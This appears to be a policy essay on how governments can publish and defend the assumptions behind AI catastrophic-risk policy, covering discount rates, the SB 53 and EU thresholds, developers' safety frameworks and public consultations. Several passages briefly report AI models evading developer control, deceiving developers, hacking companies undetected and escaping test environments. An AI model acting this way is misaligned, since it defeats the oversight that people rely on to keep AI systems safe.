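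A government can protect itself by repeating the calculation without the effects that lack direct evidence, and publishing both results. If the policy is worthwhile only when those effects are included, the public should know that. Citizens who have to pay for the policy can fairly ask for more than an estimate that nobody could ever disprove, even if some philosophers are right that it is irrational to ignore small probabilities when so much is at stake.

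#### Benefits that people would have to wait for

The value of a statistical life can also count against caution. In an earlier model, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Fairly large risks were worth taking in the model if AI also lengthened lives, because the people who gain the extra years value them highly. The online commentary *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds that the economy might keep growing without advanced AI, which would weaken the case for accepting high risks. A government that wants faster AI for medical progress should publish how many years of life it expects people to gain and how much risk it is accepting in exchange.

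#### Who pays

Cost-benefit analysis adds up costs without regard to who bears them. Spread over the whole country, $1 billion a year is about $3 a person. But suppose the policy restricts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and the cost falls on a million users, who lose $1,000 each. They might include a hospital that keeps patient records off other companies' servers, or a small firm that cannot afford a commercial model. The total cost and the break-even figure are the same, but these users have a complaint that the average citizen does not. The publication law is easier to defend in this respect, because its direct costs fall on a few large developers that create the risk.

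Officials should list the groups that would lose most from a policy and say how much each would lose. They can then consider an exemption, compensation or a narrower rule, and explain why if they reject all three.

#### Harms that people suffer now

Money and legislative time spent on preventing catastrophe cannot be spent on other problems. If a life is valued at $10 million, a road safety programme that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it saves 100 lives a year. A policy that lowers the annual chance of everyone's death by 3 in 10 million also saves 100 American lives a year on average. The expected benefit is the same, but inspectors can count road deaths and cancel a road programme that fails. Some citizens will prefer to help people who are certain to suffer, while others will care only about the expected number of lives saved.

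A minister who puts the publication law ahead of a bill against AI-enabled fraud should estimate how much more people will lose to fraud because of the delay. Putting the fraud bill first also has a downside, because it leaves the catastrophic risk unaddressed for longer. If the yearly chance of everyone's death is one in a million, doing nothing about it means accepting an average loss of 340 American lives a year. Some measures reduce this conflict. For example, a team that investigates AI incidents could help with both fraud and more dangerous misuse.

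### How American rules have valued the future

The weight that American regulators give to the future depends heavily on Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies had to report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%, and could add a lower rate when a rule had important effects on later generations. The Office of Management and Budget (2023) replaced that version in November 2023, after public comment and peer review.

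The new standard discount rate was 2%. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular No. A-4 Appendix* (2023) kept that rate until 2079 and then lowered it in steps, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. The decline follows from uncertainty about future interest rates. The office simulated 100,000 possible interest rate paths and averaged the present value of a distant benefit across them. That value is close to zero on paths with high rates, so paths with low rates make up most of the average.

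| Value today of a $1 million benefit | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 7% | $508,000 | $34,000 | $1,200 |
| At 3% | $744,000 | $228,000 | $52,000 |
| At the 2023 rates | $820,000 | $372,000 | about $152,000 |

Several peer reviewers of the draft, which proposed a rate of 1.7%, accepted a lower rate but objected to relying on only one. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist, 2024) collects their comments. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese warned that a single figure would give "a false sense of precision", and Glenn Blomquist asked for at least one alternative rate.

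The 2023 text lasted little more than a year before a January 2025 executive order (White House, 2025) required the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the guidance on federal spending programmes. The January order also requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules by removing old ones. OIRA, the office that reviews regulations, uses a 7% rate to convert those costs and savings, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

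The choice of discount rate makes a moderate difference for a danger expected within ten years. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit shrinks to about $1.04 trillion at 2% and to $646 billion at 7%. The rate matters far more over centuries. At 7%, a death 200 years from now counts for less than a 700,000th of a death today, so an agency that uses only this rate has in practice rejected longtermism, even if no one there has considered the question. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value the Future?* criticizes researchers for often presenting such choices as scientific findings when they are partly ethical, and calls for the ethical part to be made explicit.

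The two versions of the circular also differed over whose interests count. According to Hay and Xie (2023), under the 2003 text agencies are to focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, while the revision expanded the guidance on including people in other countries. According to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022), the first Trump administration's estimate of the harm from climate change was about a tenth of the Obama administration's, mainly because it included only harm within the United States. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 20 people abroad for every American, and under the restored 2003 text agencies would report the deaths abroad separately.

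## Publishing the assumptions in laws and official reports

Circular A-4 published its discount rates, so anyone could look them up and object. Laws and official reports on AI risk depend on similar choices, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe and which models are powerful enough to regulate. Governments often publish the number they chose without explaining why they chose it, and they don't publish some choices at all.

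### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the closest real equivalent of the publication law. It covers frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and makes their largest developers publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

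- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The academic threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the threshold of 50 people in SB 53. A legislator could therefore vote for SB 53 without believing that AI might end civilisation, so the law does not amount to official recognition of an extinction risk. The legislature gives its reasons in the findings at the start of the law but doesn't explain why it chose 50 people. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also gives no probability, so developers must decide for themselves how likely a risk has to be to count as "material".

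The words "single incident" contain an assumption about how AI will do harm. A million small frauds that cost $1,000 each would add up to $1 billion without counting as a catastrophe. The requirement that a cyberattack lack human oversight is narrower still. If a gang closely supervised a model while it shut down a hospital network, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, although the legislature lists AI-enabled hacking among the dangers in its findings. There may be a good reason for this, since ordinary criminal law already covers the gang, but the findings don't include one.

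The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The premise is that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its model adds. This is reasonable but can be hard to apply, because a model may add danger by collecting scattered facts and explaining them to a beginner.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to actual harm. That choice looked doubtful by September 2026, when Newsom, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited AI agents that had hacked other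 companies, sometimes undetected for months, and asked for advice on widening the definition to cover such cases.

### Why these models and these companies?

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The premise of this compute threshold is that models trained with more computation are more likely to be dangerous. A developer must publish a framework only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The legislature said it spared smaller companies to avoid burdening those "behind the frontier", though it conceded that their models might pose a catastrophic risk in future, and it gave no reason for choosing either figure.

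The committee's analysis gives part of the explanation. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Compromise is normal in legislation, but the public can't tell why a company with $400 million in revenue needs less scrutiny just from knowing that opponents wanted a higher threshold.

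The state's own advisers had warned against relying on either kind of number. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, acknowledged that compute has real advantages. Developers can estimate it before training begins, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data-centre operators may be able to check it. They also listed its weaknesses as a proxy for risk:

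- Image, video and text models need very different amounts of computation.
- Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date.
- The number says nothing about how many people use a model, or for what.
- Developers increasingly spend computation when a model is answering a question, which a training threshold misses.
- Developers can train a small model on a larger model's output, and it is unclear how much of the larger model's computation should count.

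They concluded that compute should not be used alone and works best as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look. They were also wary of thresholds based on company size, because a small organisation can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

SB 53 does add a second test, but it is based on the developer's revenue. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but does not have to publish a framework. A second test based on what the model can do, or how widely people use it, would have been closer to the advice.

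*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute thresholds on practical grounds. Few governments can yet evaluate AI systems well, so compute may be the only workable proxy. And if the rule only requires paperwork, a company covered by mistake loses little. This is a good defence of SB 53's threshold, but it would not justify using the same number to decide which models to ban.

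### The European threshold and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, although the developer can try to show otherwise. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below California's, which is 10^26. Nobody has shown that danger begins at either threshold, and both are round powers of ten, which suggests that lawmakers chose them for convenience.

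The European law is more open about this weakness because it treats the number as a default. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators can also consider a model's abilities, the size of its training data or its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model that falls below the number.

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 after consulting developers and other groups. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to assess four dangers and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, justify that decision, and report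 to the EU's AI Office.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Large-scale harm to people or society, with no figure |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Other tests | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Capabilities, users and other measures can bring in more models |
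| Who first decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| What the public sees | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

The Code requires developers to give more reasons than SB 53 does, but it lets them show the public less. Both let the developer decide first how much danger other people should accept, which is a moral premise rather than a technical detail. California may change this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for minimum standards set by the state, independent testing, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

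### What developers put in their frameworks

Because these laws rely on developers' frameworks, the assumptions in those frameworks affect the public too. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published an evaluation, later revised, of 12 of these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

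| Developer | Overall score | Score for identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by doing what at least one developer already does.

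One criterion is whether companies justify the risks they leave out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta published tests for including a risk, for instance that it must be plausible and severe, but didn't explain why the excluded risks failed them. Cohere, by contrast, said it left out autonomous and self-replicating AI because research on how likely such dangers are is still immature. Although Cohere scored low, publishing its reason was more useful than giving none, because critics can dispute it.

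None of the companies published probabilities or severity scores for the risks they had identified. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Readers can't tell whether a safeguard is strong enough unless the company says what the safeguard is supposed to achieve.

The scores assess companies' documents rather than their safety, and a company might do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI committed to share its evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026.

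SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so promising to pause training at a stated level of danger carries a legal risk that promising to "consider appropriate action" avoids. The state could reduce this incentive by specifying what every framework must contain, including the reasons for leaving out a risk.

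### Three official accounts of risk

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each acute risk (one that would occur as a distinct event), officials describe a reasonable worst case and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. Likelihood is given in bands, such as 1% to 5%, and covers two years for deliberate attacks and five years for other events. The top impact level starts at more than 1,000 deaths in Britain.

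The 2025 register does not list AI catastrophe as a separate risk on the grid, because the British government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up gradually. It covers chronic risks in a separate analysis without likelihood scores. AI can still affect acute risks on the grid, such as cyberattacks. But calling AI chronic assumes that its main harms will be slow, so a sudden loss of control would not fit the category. California's SB 53 counts only harms that happen in a single incident, which would exclude a slow loss of control. Each government should explain why it chose its definition.

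In the United States, a 2022 law required federal officials to assess threats that could set back civilisation worldwide. The RAND Corporation did much of the work and published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. The report covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. RAND could use geological records to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but gave no comparable probability for AI. It treated AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics.

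The third document, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), summarises the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and a note lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics that the previous edition covered and this one does not.

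| | Likelihoods | Methods | Dissent | Excluded risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Percentage bands for acute risks, none for AI as a chronic risk | Explains its scenarios and scales | Gives an agreed official view | Withholds some sensitive material |
| RAND's assessment | Estimates for some natural hazards, no probability for AI | Mainly reviews existing research | Discusses uncertainty and differing expert views | Limits itself to six hazards, based on the law |
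| International AI Safety Report | Uses outside forecasts and several scenarios, not one probability of catastrophe | Names the writers and describes the review | Discusses expert disagreement, but does not list rejected review comments | Names the topics it dropped |

Leaving out a probability for AI risk can be honest, given how weak the available estimates are. It becomes misleading when officials list AI in a table beside risks that have numbers, because readers may take the blank for a low score. A short note explaining why nobody could produce a defensible estimate would prevent this.

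The treatment of dissent is the easiest thing to improve. The International AI Safety Report considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Publishing the main rejected comments, with a sentence on each, would take very little work and would show readers where informed people disagreed.

### How much evidence is enough?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in useless rules and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Researchers disagree about which mistake governments should try harder to avoid.

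The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. It called for researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines, and to match possible policies to different circumstances. This is a sensible protection against expensive rules based on guesses, and it fits the idea of public justification.

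Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence is itself a policy choice, and that it favours delay. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose p is the chance that a danger is real, L is the loss from failing to act if it is real, and C is the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is the better bet when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If passing a needless law is as bad as missing a real danger, a government should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds 50%. If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad, it should act above 1%. Insisting on 95% certainty makes sense only if a needless law is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. A minister who asks for "more evidence" has therefore made a judgement about how bad each mistake is, and should publish it. The same applies to a minister who wants to act on very little evidence because the stakes are so high.

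Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence is biased, partly because developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a long run of successes can hide a danger, as it did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If companies hold much of the evidence, a government can't reasonably wait to see it before requiring them to disclose it.

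Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", which sounds much like recent arguments about AI. But researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Casper and colleagues also criticise undisclosed industry ties among the 2024 authors, which are a reason to check an argument but do not refute it.

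The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they work and what they document. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because those rules produce information. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one.

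In the 2025 California Report, Bommasani and colleagues counted historical comparisons, simulations and scientific reasoning as evidence, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They also recommended disclosure and incident reporting as ways to learn more. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as designed to generate evidence and report that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

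The remaining dispute is over which measures impose a small enough burden to adopt on weak evidence. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers, but a small developer might disagree, and information that companies must disclose can later support stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that a democracy should not be shielded from information that might change its decisions. They are right, provided legislators debate each stricter rule separately.

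California is now considering substantive regulation. One of the November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Both sides of the dispute would ask for more evidence for such a cap than SB 53 needed. The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. These are good evidence that developers' containment can fail, but much weaker evidence of what self-improving AI would do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that was stricter than SB 53, in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" but set no test for how much would be enough. Nobody can tell whether the 2026 incidents met his standard or whether the standard changed.

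### When secrecy is justified

Some evidence about catastrophic risk is dangerous to publish. A test report might describe how a model helped someone make a pathogen, or reveal an unfixed security flaw. Companies also have trade secrets, and whistleblowers may need anonymity. None of these reasons justifies hiding a threshold, a moral premise or a broad range of likelihoods, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing them.

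Bommasani and colleagues suggest that officials can publish general descriptions of a risk, especially if it has already appeared in other models, and can tell the people able to fix a specific flaw before they tell everyone else. They also suggest that information a company's competitors already have can usually be made public, while sensitive commercial information can go to the government alone. Casper and colleagues similarly propose a redacted version of each document for the public and a complete one for the authorities.

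SB 53 follows part of this advice. A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The law makes much less public about models that developers use internally before releasing them, or never release at all. Developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Legislators exempted these summaries from California's public records law as another concession to opponents. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual report on safety incidents, with combined and anonymous details, but it does not have to include the summaries. The state could safely publish how many summaries it received and how many found a risk above the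 developer's own limit. Without even those totals, the public has little means of judging whether the most advanced systems are under control.

When officials withhold evidence that a policy depends on, they should say which premise the evidence supports and ask an independent person with access to it to confirm that the public summary is fair. They should also set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold it, since the details of a security flaw, for example, may need to stay secret for only a few weeks.

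### A checklist for published documents

These questions apply equally to a document that calls for action against catastrophic risk and to one that dismisses it.

1. **What counts as a catastrophe?** Look for a number of deaths or an amount of damage, and check whether slow or scattered harms count.
2. **Why is each threshold where it is?** A reason for having a threshold is not a reason for the particular number.
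3. **Who falls outside the rules?** Try to describe a dangerous model or company that the definitions would miss.
4. **How likely is the harm?** If there is no estimate, the document should explain why, and should not let a blank look like a low score.
5. **Which risks did the authors leave out?** Each major exclusion needs a reason that a critic could dispute.
6. **Who decides how much risk is acceptable?** If a company decides, its answer should be public and specific enough for someone to check.
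7. **What would count as enough evidence?** "There is little evidence" should come with an account of where people looked, and of what finding would change the policy.
8. **Where did experts disagree?** Look for the main objections that the authors rejected, and their replies.
9. **What is secret, and why?** The public should know what kind of information is missing, which conclusions depend on it and who has checked it.
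10. **Can a reader trace the recommendation back to its premises?** Choose one measure and look for the evidence that it would work. If the document shows only that the danger is serious, the case for that measure is incomplete.

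## Consulting the public and interested groups

Publishing an assumption lets people object to it, but few citizens will read a government report and work out where to send an objection. A consultation asks for their views directly. Officials can invite written comments, hold meetings, commission opinion polls, or bring together a randomly selected group of citizens for several weekends. These methods reach very different people. A government can also collect thousands of replies without testing any of the premises its policy depends on.

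### What to ask, whom to ask and when

Officials tend to ask about mechanisms. For the publication law, they might ask how often developers should update their plans or how large the fine should be. The answers can improve the law, but officials who ask only these questions are assuming that it is worth having. Citizens who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy, or who expect companies to publish empty plans, have nowhere to say so. Asking about the premises gives them a chance to object, though officials need to consult different people about each type of premise.

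| Premise | Example question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What do developers already tell the public about their safety tests? | Developers, their staff and outside testers |
| Causal | Did other industries become safer after companies had to publish their plans? | Researchers, and regulators of those industries |
| Forecast | How likely is it that an AI model will help someone to cause mass deaths within five years? | Forecasters and scientists, who should give ranges |
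| Moral | How long a delay to useful products would you accept for a lower risk? | A random sample of citizens |
| Feasibility | Could the state hire enough people to check the plans? | Civil servants, the regulated companies and critics of both |

Anyone can answer an open call for comments, so the people who reply are self-selected. That does little harm when officials want facts, because one engineer can correct an error even if nobody else writes in. Self-selection matters much more for moral premises. If 5,000 people write to say that a risk is unacceptable, officials learn that those people care a lot, but not what the rest of the public thinks.

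Officials need a draft specific enough for people to criticise, but they should publish it while they can still change their minds. On a large question they can consult twice, first on the premises and later on the wording of the rules.

Governments should also say at the start what they will do with the answers. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, use a scale from IAP2, an association of people who run consultations. The scale ranges from informing the public, through consulting, involving and collaborating with it, to empowering it, which means carrying out whatever the public decides. Governments that invite comments on AI usually stop at consulting, where they listen and then decide themselves. That is defensible if they answer the main objections, saying what they changed and why they rejected the rest.

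### California's working group

In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on frontier AI. Their working group sent a draft report to 24 expert reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate extinction risk. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 with an online feedback form and gave people three weeks to reply.

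The form had five optional questions: what readers found valuable, which factors would affect California's path on AI governance, where scientists struggled to agree, how Californians could benefit from frontier AI, and which publications the group should read. The question about scientific disagreement came closest to testing a premise. None covered whether catastrophic risk deserved priority over other AI problems, or how much risk Californians should accept.

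Bommasani and colleagues report that the group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. That is a reasonable balance among organised groups, but the submissions provide almost no evidence of what the state's 39 million residents think.

The group promised not to publish individual responses, but some senders published their own, and three of these show how much the requests differed.

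The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit, praised the draft's focus on transparency and asked for more detail. It wanted developers to describe their safety tests fully enough for independent experts to repeat them, and to let outsiders test models before release. It also suggested regular disclosure, because many small updates can together change a model considerably even if none seems to need a new report. It warned that forcing companies to publish information could conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak.

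Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, focused on legal design. They defended compute thresholds as "an excellent initial filter", provided a capable body keeps the list of covered models up to date. They opposed shielding companies from lawsuits while the size of the risk is uncertain. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers who reveal a danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law.

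The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of color, argued that outside experts were not enough and that the people an AI system affects most should help design it. It also wanted consumers to be able to report harms to a state database, where officials could spot patterns of discrimination that no single complaint would show.

The final report appeared in June with a summary of the feedback and a list of changes. Comparing the two shows which premises moved.

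| Premise | What commenters said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute is a good enough measure of danger. | Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection. All saw serious flaws. | The report criticised relying on compute alone more strongly. |
| The state may require companies to publish safety information. | CDT raised the First Amendment. | The report acknowledged the constitutional problem. |
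| Incident reports will produce useful evidence. | Some wanted precise definitions, and others warned about practical hurdles and costs. | The report put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition. |
| The histories of tobacco and fossil fuels are a guide to AI. | AI companies cooperate more, and the examples leave out policies that failed. | The report said more about companies' incentives and about state and federal roles. |
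| California is able to oversee frontier AI. | Several doubted that the state had the expertise. | The group treated the topic as out of scope. |

The final report also clarified that its proposed "safe harbors" would protect outside researchers and not AI companies, which fits the concern Arnold and colleagues had raised in their published letter. Because the group didn't attribute comments to anyone, this doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. The group's list of changes doesn't include CDT's regular disclosure intervals or the Greenlining Institute's proposals for community design and consumer reporting. The final report does recommend voluntary reports from users alongside compulsory ones from developers, but the group didn't list this as a revision.

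The out-of-scope topics included jobs, education, specific uses of AI, public funding for research, and the choice between open and closed models. The advisory group had to limit its scope somehow, and it followed its understanding of the governor's request. But that request had already made frontier models the priority, so commenters who cared more about jobs could not challenge the ranking. The exclusion of regulatory capacity is harder to defend. Some commenters argued that a state without enough expertise could write rules that fail or do harm. If they are right, several of the report's recommendations lose their value without that expertise.

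The group's reply was better than most because it set out the objections and listed the revisions section by section. However, the group wrote that it "maintains different views on many of these critiques" without answering them one by one. A sentence explaining why it rejected each objection would have let critics see whether it had a good reason.

### Drafting the European Code of Practice

The European process was much larger. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts (Euronews, 2025) to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting, which the Commission limited to eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August 2024. The experts then published successive drafts, so participants could see whether their comments had changed the text and comment again, whereas Californians had only one draft to respond to.

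Critics objected to the extra access that AI companies received. The first draft drew on a general consultation and, according to the European Commission, on a separate workshop for companies that provide general-purpose models. After the third draft, the Commission offered these companies and national governments further workshops of their own. The experts also planned additional sessions for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models.

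The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies used the process to weaken the Code. It worked with another campaign group, LobbyControl, and drew on interviews and lobbying papers, including a confidential one in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to complain that the drafts were watering down the law (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). By June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, were accusing the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end.

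Model developers' greater access does not prove that they had greater influence. They know more than anyone about how they test their systems, and the Commission needed them to sign a voluntary code. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry groups found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought its drafters had deferred to companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the Code is balanced, since one side may be right. The most useful testimony comes from Brando Benifei, one of the members who had protested in March. He said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that companies had "obtained important concessions".

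Some of those concessions may have followed from good technical arguments and others from pressure. If the Commission published the minutes and papers of every company workshop, with trade secrets removed, outsiders could tell which were which.

The dispute was about more than technical detail, because the experts who wrote the Code had to settle questions that an elected parliament had left open. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left its provisions relatively vague. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a complaint from a member of parliament about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code.

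### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The US government consulted far more people about its AI Action Plan, but asked them a narrower question. According to NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, the government asked for actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and prevent unnecessary burdens on companies. People who doubted that dominance was the right goal, or who thought a race would be dangerous, had to go outside the question to say so.

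By the March 2025 deadline the government had received 10,068 responses. IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 93% of the responses. Most of their comments were very short, and about 95% of these individuals wrote about copyright, often out of concern for artists. IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. About one in eight of these recommendations concerned evidence of AI's risks, such as safety tests and incident reports. Frontier AI developers hold much of this evidence, but they tended to avoid the topic and write about infrastructure and deregulation.

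The White House published the plan in July 2025. IAPP compared it with the organisations' comments and found that it took up their requests for AI training, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. The plan left out copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. It also made opposing "woke AI" a high priority, though few organisations had mentioned it. For supporters of action on catastrophic risk, the plan included some research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and better evaluations.

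Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software that identifies topics from patterns of words. They found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns and gives less space to those of individuals, who wrote about AI's effects on life. This doesn't show that companies changed the government's mind, because President Trump had set the goal of dominance in January, before anyone commented. The government and the companies may have agreed from the start.

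Nearly 9,000 people had written about copyright, but the plan does not mention it. Trump did say in a speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. If the plan had included that position and a reason for it, those people would have had an answer they could dispute.

| | California | EU Code of Practice | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the consultation | One draft report | Successive drafts of the Code | Actions to strengthen American dominance in AI |
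| Participation | More than 60 submissions | Nearly 1,000 people at the opening meeting | 10,068 submissions |
| Who took part | Mostly academia, industry and civil society | Stakeholders who had registered | Mostly individuals writing about copyright |
| Premise that was not open to challenge | Frontier models deserve the attention. | Systemic risk needs special rules. | The United States should dominate AI. |
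| Reply | A summary of objections and a list of changes | New drafts | A plan that does not mention the most common concern |

### Decisions already made, mass comments and missing replies

Some governments ask for comments when it is too late to use them. Aaronson and Moreno report that Colombia's science ministry released a draft AI roadmap in January 2024, opened its consultation two days later and closed it after just over a week. The ministry received 73 replies, more than half from academics, and one person complained that the draft was hard to find. It published the final version six days after the deadline. The ministry told the researchers that it had used relevant contributions, but nobody could check this claim because the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

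The US government made a different mistake in 2024, when it asked about the risks of AI models that anyone can download. Its request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most of the 326 people and groups who responded answered only a few of the questions, and the resulting report did not show how their answers had influenced it.

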